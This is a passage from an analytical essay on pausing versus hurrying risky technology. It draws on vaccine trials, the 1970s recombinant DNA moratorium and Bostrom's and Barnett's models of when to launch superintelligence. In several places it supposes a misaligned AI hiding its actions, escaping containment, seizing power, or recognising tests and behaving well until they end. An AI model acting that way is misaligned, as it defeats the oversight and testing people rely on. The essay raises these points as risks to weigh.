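Companies still ran large randomised trials. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes how a new network prepared trial sites and common protocols for several vaccines at once. The trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine enrolled about 43,500 people, half of whom received a placebo. Eight people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group developed COVID-19, an efficacy of 95%. In Moderna's trial of about 30,400 people, the numbers were 11 and 185, an efficacy of 94%. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a median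 of two months of safety data after the last dose, and it authorised the two vaccines on 11 and 18 December. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* concludes that companies submitted more efficacy data than is usual for a vaccine, and that the extra risk was financial.

The trials were also shorter because so many people were catching the virus that enough cases to test the vaccines accumulated within months. A vaccine trial for a rare disease would have taken much longer, however much the government spent.

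In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed speeding up vaccine testing by replacing the final trial with a challenge study, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* reports that they argued this would bring a vaccine months earlier and save thousands of lives. A challenge study can show quickly whether a vaccine works, but testing a few healthy young volunteers reveals little about its safety in older people. Challenge studies might also have saved less time than their supporters hoped, because doses were still scarce when the FDA authorised the first vaccines.

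The death toll was a much stronger argument for haste in 2020 than in 1955. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 worldwide in its first year, or 1.2 million a month on average. At that rate, starting three months later would have meant about 3.6 million more deaths. The actual number would have depended on which waves of infection arrived in the meantime and how fast countries vaccinated, but even a tenth of that estimate would be far more than the figures for 1955.

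### Paying for speed and skipping checks

A programme can save time by running several steps at once or by leaving out some checks. Running steps in parallel mostly risks money, but leaving out a check can expose people to a fault it would have caught. The 1955 programme did both. The foundation's early order of vaccine caused no harm in itself, and if the federal laboratory had then tested every lot properly, the stock would only have stayed in storage for a few more weeks. Warp Speed did far more work in parallel and kept the main checks.

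But people don't always know they are leaving out a check. The Public Health Service argued that the vaccine's rapid progress had created problems that only more knowledge and experience could solve. This is partly true, since the theory of inactivation was wrong and nobody had made such a vaccine on this scale before. The argument is less convincing about the discarded lots, because the companies had records of them all along. More money can pay for known checks, but it may take time to discover what else needs checking.

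Parallel production can also create pressure to use what was made. In February 1976 a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and the US government decided to vaccinate the population before it could spread. By December clinics had vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the virus was not spreading, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Doctors had noticed an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the excess at about ten cases per million vaccinations, which implies roughly 400 extra cases. The government abandoned the programme. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, a scientist who had advised President Gerald Ford defends his insistence on vaccinating at once instead of stockpiling,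 given what was known at the time. *Reflections* adds that if the virus had spread, protection against the flu would have far outweighed the small risk. But with a stockpile, the government could have responded almost as quickly, and nobody would have faced the side effect unless the virus began to spread.

An ordinary trial would have been too small to reveal that side effect. At ten extra cases per million people, the roughly 22,000 who received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial would have had about 0.2 extra cases in total. Even a careful vaccine programme therefore has to monitor for rare harms after release and be ready to stop.

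### Why AI may be harder to recall

In 1955 officials could stop because the harm was easy to recognise. Polio was rare in some of the affected areas at that time of year, cases appeared a week or two after the injections, and in about two-thirds of the vaccinated children who were paralysed, paralysis began in the injected limb. Investigators traced the source by lot number. Six reports were enough for officials to order a recall, and the rest of the programme resumed within weeks. The recall could not help those already paralysed, and the virus had begun to spread to unvaccinated relatives.

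An AI failure might offer none of these advantages. A misaligned system could hide what it was doing, so there might be no early cluster of cases to investigate. Developers can withdraw a model from their own servers, but they can't recall copies that others have taken. If the first clear failure is an AI seizing power, nobody may be able to suspend the programme and write better tests. The vaccine trials also measured the outcome that mattered in the kind of people who would later be vaccinated, whereas Leike expects that humans will eventually be unable to check what advanced models produce.

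Parallel work is also less safe for AI than it was for vaccines, because a model can do harm before it is released, whereas a dose in a warehouse can't infect anyone. Developers could safely pay in advance for security, monitoring and outside testers, and governments could negotiate inspections while alignment research continues. Building data centres early would also save time, but their owners would then want to use them. Training a more capable model before finishing tests of the current one would be more dangerous.

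## Recombinant DNA: a research pause with conditions for ending it

In July 1974, molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments before anyone had come to harm, whereas the makers of the polio and COVID-19 vaccines checked for faults while production went ahead. The biologists resumed seven months later under strict rules, and the US government loosened them over the following years as the danger came to look smaller. Of the historical cases, this is the closest to stopping, solving the problem and then going fast. But the scientists resumed because they thought they could contain the danger, though they still did not know how large it was.

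### Cutting and joining DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different sources. Bacteria make enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, and her colleague Ronald Davis found that one of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA cut with it will attach to each other. A second enzyme then seals the join. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used this method to combine genes in a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria copied the new genes whenever they divided. Cohen, Boyer and a student of Berg's soon did the same with frog DNA, which suggested that bacteria could one day make human insulin (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

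The method was also easy. Berg said it "made it possible for anybody to do anything", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

*E. coli* lives in the human intestine and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Scientists feared that a laboratory strain carrying a gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance might escape and pass the gene on. They also worried about cancer. Mertz had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan in June 1971 and telephoned Berg to object. Berg later shelved that part of the work.

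Some evidence about SV40 already existed, because early polio vaccine grown in monkey cells had carried the virus to several million people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that scientists who reviewed the data in January 1973 found no sign that cancer rates had changed. But nobody knew what the virus's genes would do inside a gut bacterium.

### The Berg letter

When Boyer described the new method at a conference in June 1973, participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The academy put Berg in charge. On 26 July 1974, he and ten others, including Boyer and Cohen, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, now known as the Berg letter. They asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins, and joining DNA from animal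 viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before doing the same with other animal DNA.

The pause was to last until someone had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Berg and his co-signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Both conditions were vague because they did not specify what evidence would be enough. They were more definite about the timetable, proposing an international meeting early in 1975 that in practice set the length of the pause. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, to oversee experiments on the hazards and to write guidelines.

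Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was universally observed and was the first voluntary one in the history of science.

### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They had little data on the hazards, and Fredrickson points out that the experiments they had put off were the ones that would eventually have to supply it. Because they couldn't evaluate the hazards properly, they concentrated on preventing the spread of recombinant organisms. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. One group designed a safer carrier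 virus overnight.

On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be personally liable for accidents. The organisers then stayed up to draft a statement, and the next morning a large majority agreed that the pause was over and work should proceed with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the final text. They included Cohen, who objected that he had not seen the wording, and James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter but now wanted to lift the moratorium without such detailed restrictions.

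The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes, with no sign of added danger | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
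| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or unsorted DNA from mammals into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
| High | Making organisms that could seriously harm people or ecosystems | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened strains |

Some experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that might make a harmful product. Berg and colleagues wanted safeguards to be strictest at first and to change as knowledge improved.

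### From strict rules to human insulin

An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference, and the NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines required physical and biological containment and prohibited the deliberate release of modified organisms, according to an NIH notice. Privately funded companies did not have to follow them.

Evidence soon accumulated that the risk was low. At a conference in Falmouth in 1977, scientists dismissed the fear that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could turn into a dangerous gut microbe. Biologists also discovered that stretches of other DNA interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria can't edit these out, so they were unlikely to make working proteins from natural animal genes. By February 1978, Berg had counted more than 250 studies with no indication of harm.

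The NIH relaxed its rules that December. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, who was then the agency's director, says this followed a long struggle. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught them, as Berg and Singer (1995) note in *The recombinant DNA controversy*.

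The strict rules affected the race to make insulin but did not stop it. Copying the natural human gene required a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Genentech, the company Boyer co-founded in 1976, avoided this requirement by building an artificial gene from chemicals, and its bacteria produced human insulin in September 1978. The FDA approved the product in October 1982. Most people with diabetes could already use insulin from pigs and cattle, so a delay would have harmed them far less than a delay in COVID-19 vaccines would have harmed people in 2020.

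### Why scientists kept to it

The pause required relatively little of a fairly small community, and everyone knew the date on which the matter would come up for decision. Researchers depended on a few laboratories for the enzymes and plasmids, and Berg could question the people who telephoned for materials. The NIH paid for much of the work in the United States and some of it in Europe, so anyone who defied the letter had reason to worry about their next grant. The signatories were also stopping their own work, as David Baltimore did when he put aside his studies of polio, unlike most people who signed the 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months.

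Scientists also feared that the government would impose harsher rules if they did not regulate themselves. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) thinks this fear is why the conference accepted rules at all.

Commercial interests were small in 1974, but they were already growing. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method that November, during the pause. Cobb writes that Berg was horrified when he learned of it shortly before Asilomar. If the participants had known, self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich. Two years after Asilomar, UCSF researchers who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that after discovering the breach, they kept working with the resulting bacteria, which they eventually destroyed. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that it "seemed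 almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The pause might have been much harder to enforce if Berg had proposed it in 1977.

### The public, weapons and ethics

Berg chose the participants himself. The organisers invited 16 journalists and a few lawyers, but no representatives of the wider public. The activist group Science for the People asked in an open letter for the moratorium to be extended until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told the scientists they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society. Fifty years later he recalled that most of the scientists had been excited about doing the work, according to WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*.

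In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) replies that the scientists won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves and letting reporters watch. This is only partly convincing. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month moratorium when it learned that Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. *Taking responsibility*, an anniversary critique, argues that scientific self-regulation has created distrust in the long run.

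Involving the public did not end the research in Cambridge. A board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and the city then wrote the NIH guidelines into local law. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) concludes that such local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry operate.

The organisers deliberately left out human genetic engineering. Berg and Singer explain that they had little time and that such uses were speculative and far from imminent. This is a reasonable defence for leaving out gene therapy, but a weaker one for biological weapons. When Baltimore opened the conference, he called the technology possibly the most potent one for biological warfare, then ruled the subject out of the discussion. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use, but the organisers left this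 out too. They may have thought the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later, would cover it. But Cobb (2025) writes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA. Given that programme and the lack of inspectors, it is hard to be sure that everyone observed the pause.

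A narrow agenda did make agreement easier. In February 2025, 300 people from six continents, including activists, artists and Indigenous representatives, met at Asilomar to discuss biotechnology more broadly. They could not agree on a single position and published 27 separate statements, each of which needed support from only 10% of attendees.

### Did the pause make anyone safer?

Berg and Singer accept that the people who saw no risk in 1975 were right. By the time they wrote, scientists had done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. On this view, the pause prevented no harm and led to almost four years of rules that were stricter than necessary. Watson had called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" in the 1970s. But at the fiftieth anniversary, Baltimore told Distillations that things would have been "a lot worse" without it, though he may have meant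 the public reaction as much as disease.

The lack of accidents in the early years doesn't by itself show that the organisms were harmless, because containment and weakened strains may have prevented harm. There were also too few early studies to rule out rare disasters. Even if Berg's 250 studies were independent trials, a 1.2% chance of harm in each would still have produced a clean record about 5% of the time (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). A 1.2% risk per study would be unacceptable if the harm were an epidemic.

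Direct tests of the feared mechanism are more informative. Two British scientists presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria, and this would have been true with or without a pause. The safety record also became better evidence after the NIH had removed most of the precautions, because those precautions could no longer explain it. By 2004, Berg could cite a record covering hundreds of millions of experiments.

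When Berg had his own staff tested in 1973, all of them had antibodies to SV40. Nobody was ill, but ordinary laboratory practice had clearly not kept the virus away from them. If the hybrids had been dangerous, better containment could have saved lives. The pause probably prevented little harm, but it was a sensible precaution given what scientists knew in 1974. The later rules are harder to defend, because the NIH took until the end of 1978 to act on evidence that was largely available in 1977. Anyone who wants to pause and then move fast also needs a way to lift restrictions promptly.

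### Whether AI developers could do the same

Fewer organisations build frontier AI than were ready to use recombinant DNA in 1974, which should make agreement easier. But the AI developers are commercial rivals in competing countries, and no funder supports them all. Berg doubted in 2004 that another Asilomar could succeed where economic interests or deep conflicts of values divided people. Cobb argues that the time to debate a technology is before it becomes a commercial reality, and that for AI it is already too late to do much. Cobb may be too pessimistic, since some developers have proposed pacing plans, but they would have to give up far more than Berg's colleagues did.

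Checking compliance would also be harder. Academic biologists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, so most who ran a forbidden experiment would eventually have revealed it. An AI company can train a model and use it internally without telling anyone.

Biologists could also study the danger on a small scale, with a weakened strain in a small flask, and K-12 would be the same organism the following year. AI researchers can experiment on small models, but each new generation has new abilities, and they lack a theory to predict how it will behave. They might therefore learn little about a much stronger system from ten years of safe experience with weaker ones. Containment is also less reliable for AI, because a capable system might work out how to escape, whereas a weakened bacterium would not survive outside the laboratory.

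An AI pause could set a fixed date for a decision, as the Berg letter did. But the scientists at Asilomar could agree to resume after seven months because they had a plausible method of containment. If AI developers reached the date without one, they would have to choose between extending the pause and resuming without adequate protection.

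## Bostrom's calculations of when to build superintelligence

The biologists at Asilomar ended their pause once they thought they could contain the danger, but they did not calculate how long a pause would be worthwhile. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, weighed delay against risk for advanced technology in general and concluded that people should accept even millions of years of delay to make a permanent catastrophe slightly less likely. In 2026, he did a similar calculation for superintelligence and found that a wait of months or a few years was usually enough.

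Bostrom's answers differ mainly because he counted different people. An impersonal view includes the value of possible future people, while a person-affecting view includes only what happens to people who exist now or will exist whatever we decide.

### Millions of years for one percentage point

Bostrom first calculated how many possible lives are lost when technological progress is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, a civilisation that settled them all would have 10²³ people. About 10²³ possible lives would then be lost for each century of delay, or more than ten trillion every second. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. On these figures, bringing technology forward by one second would do more good than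 almost any charity.

But Bostrom told utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, to "minimize existential risk" rather than put speed first. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could hasten or delay settling them only by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it. A catastrophe that ends civilisation would lose all of it, so reducing its probability by one percentage point is also worth 1%. Bostrom therefore valued each percentage point of risk reduction at more than 10 million years of delay.

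This exchange rate assumes that distant lives matter as much as present ones. If value shrank by 1% for every year of delay, raising the chance of success from 90% to 91% would justify waiting only about 13 months. The exchange rate also applies only to delays that reduce the risk.

At the end of the 2003 paper, Bostrom considered the person-affecting view. If nobody alive could hope to benefit from settling space, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That would be a huge disaster, but one comparable to the toll of poverty and disease. If some living people might survive long enough to gain vastly longer lives, they would have a strong reason to want the technology before they died of old age. They would have to balance the risk of dying while they waited against the risk of a catastrophe.

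### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the benefits of building superintelligence sooner against the danger of building it too soon. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without treatment, and a better surgeon may become available later. Bostrom rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe.

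About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay would lead to tens of millions more deaths. This is the strongest argument against waiting, but it depends on superintelligence curing ageing and on treatments reaching most people soon afterwards.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

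(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

When readers objected to the 97% figure, Bostrom replied in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it is only the level of risk at which life expectancy breaks even. He added that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading. The readers' mistake was understandable, because his table of limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

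The 97% break-even risk also depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the 25th century as much as next year. If people discount future years by 3% annually, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years they already expect are worth about 18. The break-even risk then falls to about 44%.

### When to stop waiting

In practice people can also launch later, after more safety research. A simplified version of Bostrom's model shows how long this is worthwhile. Let m be the annual rate at which people die of other causes, p the probability that a launch would kill everyone, and r the annual rate at which research reduces p. A person's chance of surviving both the wait of t years and the launch is

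e^(−mt) × (1 − p).

Waiting slightly longer raises the chance of a safe launch in proportion to r·p, but more people die first, which costs m(1 − p). Waiting therefore pays as long as

r·p / (1 − p) > m.

The best time to launch is when p has fallen to m / (m + r).

Suppose that m is 2.5% a year, p starts at 50%, and r is 25% a year. People should then launch after about 6.8 years, when the risk is down to 9%. Waiting that long raises their chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits from 50% to 77%. Bostrom also counts the years people live before the launch and their small risk of death afterwards, which makes the wait 6.9 years.

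He notes that Binder published a similar rule in 2021, in which m is the risk to humanity as a whole from causes other than superintelligence. If that risk is 0.1% a year and the other figures stay the same, the best wait is about 19 years, and the risk at launch is only 0.4%. This version doesn't count individual deaths as losses, so there is more time for research. A leader who fears losing a war next year faces a much higher m than humanity does, and may launch far too early from everyone else's point of view.

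*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following waits for people who value all years of life equally.

| Annual fall in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

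The best wait is short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low. It is often short when research is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. With an initial risk of 50% and an annual improvement of 1%, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. That launch would still be dangerous, and it is best only because people would otherwise die of other causes while the risk barely changed.

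The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it implies about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today will die decades from now, and the current death rate is about 0.75% a year. With m at 0.75%, the wait in the example grows from 6.8 years to about 11, and the risk at launch falls from 9% to 3%. The best wait would be slightly shorter than this, because the death rate would rise as people aged.

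### Impatience and caution

Bostrom tests how preferences change the best time to launch superintelligence. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait drops to 6.7 years. Raising the discount rate to 5% then shortens it to 5.7 years, because impatient people also dislike waiting for a better life.

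Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this caution by making each additional year worth less than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics. The recommended wait then rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. A decision-maker with ordinary impatience and caution would still launch with about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

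### Fast to AGI, then a pause

So far, safety research has improved at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once AGI existed, because researchers could study the real system instead of guessing about it, and use it to help with their work. He assumes that risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and by 25% over the following year. For the next five years it falls by 5% or 10% a year, and after that by 2% a year.

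In many of his scenarios, the best pause after reaching AGI lasts from a few months to 1.3 years. If AGI were available today and research progressed at the slower of the two middle rates, the best pause would be 1.3 years at a 50% risk and 6.3 years at an 80% risk. Both pauses end exactly when he assumes that research slows down, so the recommendation for a short pause largely reflects the schedule he chose. In the 50% case, 1.3 years of research would still reduce the risk only to about 26%.

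The same schedule can favour reaching AGI faster. Suppose AGI is five years away and research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. If the initial risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which is 3.7 years sooner than launching after five years. If the initial risk is 80%, it is better to use all five years and then wait another 2.2. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

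This advice assumes that hurrying to AGI doesn't make the first system more dangerous, and that its developers would still be willing to pause. Both assumptions are doubtful, because developers in a race have reasons to cut safety work, and the Manhattan Project continued after its original reason had gone. The AGI would also have to stay under control while researchers studied it, but some dangerous systems could do harm before any public launch.

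Tests could help developers decide how long to pause. In Bostrom's model, developers do not know the initial risk, which may be anywhere from 1% to 99%. They run a new test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10% or 20% risk therefore usually passes, but a very risky one tends to fail repeatedly.

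The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk is slightly higher, because good results justify going ahead. Real tests may be less trustworthy than the ones in these calculations, since a misaligned system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Bostrom also points out that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

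### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could make matters worse, though he does not conclude that governments should oppose every pause. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept a later one. Research could move to less careful countries or into secret programmes. An exemption for national security could put more research under military control, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Governments might build oppressive systems to enforce the rules, or keep extending a temporary halt until it became permanent. Chips and algorithms could also improve during a pause, leading to a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

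Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. This needs no new enforcement system and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is a few months, shorter than many of the pauses he calculates, so the 1.3-year pause would probably require an agreement between rivals. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. Such an agreement could fail in several of the ways he describes.

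One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that most items on the list describe a failed pause, and that governments already control nuclear material without global totalitarianism. The nuclear example is a fair answer to the claim that enforcement must be oppressive. The reply is weaker against the other items, because people deciding whether to attempt a pause have to consider how likely it is to fail.

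### Adding political risk

The probability p covers only the danger that the system itself kills everyone. An aligned superintelligence could still start a war on its owner's orders, help a small group seize power, or fail to deliver the benefits that justify the risk. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires got to live longer. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours.

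A second risk can represent these dangers. Let q be the probability that a launch ends in political catastrophe even though the system is aligned, and let s be the annual rate at which political work reduces q. The quantity to maximise becomes

e^(−mt) × (1 − p) × (1 − q),

and waiting pays as long as

r·p / (1 − p) + s·q / (1 − q) > m.

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Keep m at 2.5% a year.

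| Situation at the start | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| p = 50%, falling at 25% a year; no political risk | 6.8 years | 9% |
| Alignment solved (p = 0); q = 20%, falling at 20% a year | 2.9 years | 11% |
| Alignment solved; q = 20%, not falling | None | 20% |
| p = 50% and q = 20%, falling at the same rates as above | 8.2 years | 10% in total |

Solving alignment therefore doesn't always mean that people should launch at once. If the political risk starts at 20%, waiting improves a person's chance of survival when that risk falls by more than 10% a year. If it falls by 20% a year, the best wait is 2.9 years, which raises the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch only from 80% to about 83%. If m, the yearly death rate during the wait, is 0.75%, as it is now, the best wait grows to about 8.6 years.

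If governments spend the time arguing and q stays at 20%, the delay only leads to more deaths. If rivals catch up and start an arms race, q rises and the delay is worse still. People who want to wait for better politics therefore need a plan for improving it, such as negotiating inspections or deciding who will control the system.

The illustration treats the two risks as independent, although a race could raise both. It counts every political catastrophe as if it killed everyone, although some would be milder and lasting enslavement could be worse than death. It leaves out the value of life during the wait and any improvement in quality of life afterwards. It also assumes that risks fall at constant rates, that AI already in use causes no extra deaths, and that someone can choose the launch date.

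### Objections to the person-affecting calculation

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the 2026 paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When a reader predicted that people would cite it to argue for acceleration anyway, Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

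Many critics reject the person-affecting view, the premise that only existing people matter. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Existing people also care about what happens after they die, including whether their grandchildren have children. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complicated moral view and would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He added that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might exist in the distant future, and care relatively little about living people in other countries.

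How governments behave doesn't settle how they should behave, and the most damaging objection to using the short waits as policy is that even a little concern for future people makes them much longer. A reader reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy was still about 1,000 years. If people would give up half, the wait was at least 28 years in every case the reader tested.

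Medicine might also extend life without AGI. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI, since most of them would still be alive. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, and readers criticised this gap in a paper that models so much else. Even the prospect of a breakthrough should lengthen the wait. Lowering m from 2.5% to 1% in the first worked example raises the wait from 6.8 to about 10 years.

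In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, readers suggested longevity research and cryonics, the preservation of bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far. AI short of general superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause as late as possible. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing cryonics methods already work, but very few people use them. Neither answer shows that investing in longevity research would be a worse gamble than hurrying to build superintelligence. He agrees that progress in either field would justify a longer wait.

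The surgery analogy also leaves out consent, because a heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company or government that launched superintelligence would decide for everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ. Someone who is old, sick or poor has less to lose and should usually prefer an earlier launch, while a healthy young person has more reason to wait for a safer one. He argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour launching sooner.

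Bostrom told his critics that calculating the harms and benefits is separate from deciding who should choose, just as a doctor can explain the odds and leave the choice to the patient. That is right, but the calculation cannot justify a launch by someone who never asked the people affected. It adds up everyone's expected years of life, so a large enough gain can outweigh any number of refusals. One reader noted that the simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from allowing technology to advance. Those reasons concern rights and fairness, which his model does not include.

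### Barnett's case for accelerating now

Matthew Barnett, an advocate of faster AI development, reaches a stronger conclusion than Bostrom. He argues that AI would soon bring billions of living people better medicine and greater prosperity, while nobody can reliably predict its effects over millions of years. Experts still disagree even about what a housing policy will do in 20 years. He therefore thinks governments should judge AI by its effects on people alive today, as they judge policies on other issues.

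Barnett also denies that *Astronomical Waste* applies to AI. An asteroid could leave the Earth without intelligent life, but AI systems that killed humanity would probably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps settle the galaxy. He would consider this a terrible disaster for the eight billion people who died, but not the loss of all future value. He weighs this risk against a possible benefit, since an AI capable of wiping out humanity would probably also be capable of curing ageing.

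He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people might die in that decade. At 170,000 deaths a day, the total would be closer to 620 million, and AI could not prevent all of them, but his conclusion still holds. He thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that pausing would barely lower it. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He expects AI to improve in the same way, and sees no evidence that current models' good behaviour is deceptive.

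Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the distant future, can reply that survival of some intelligence isn't enough, because existential risk in Bostrom's sense also covers a lasting loss of potential. An AI civilisation might have no conscious members, or might pursue goals that nobody would consider worthwhile. Barnett finds it hard to believe that sophisticated AI systems would lack moral value merely because they run on computers. He may be right, but his argument needs more than a good chance of that. If there were a 10% chance that the successors' future would be worthless, preventing one percentage point of takeover risk would still be worth over a million years of delay at Bostrom's exchange rate.

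Barnett also reasonably asks for evidence that a delay would permanently change the distant future instead of just postponing AI control. Longtermists can answer him only if the extra time leads to better alignment or better political arrangements, which the first superintelligent systems might then preserve. They have to show that the extra time would produce these improvements, but they don't have to predict the next billion years in detail.

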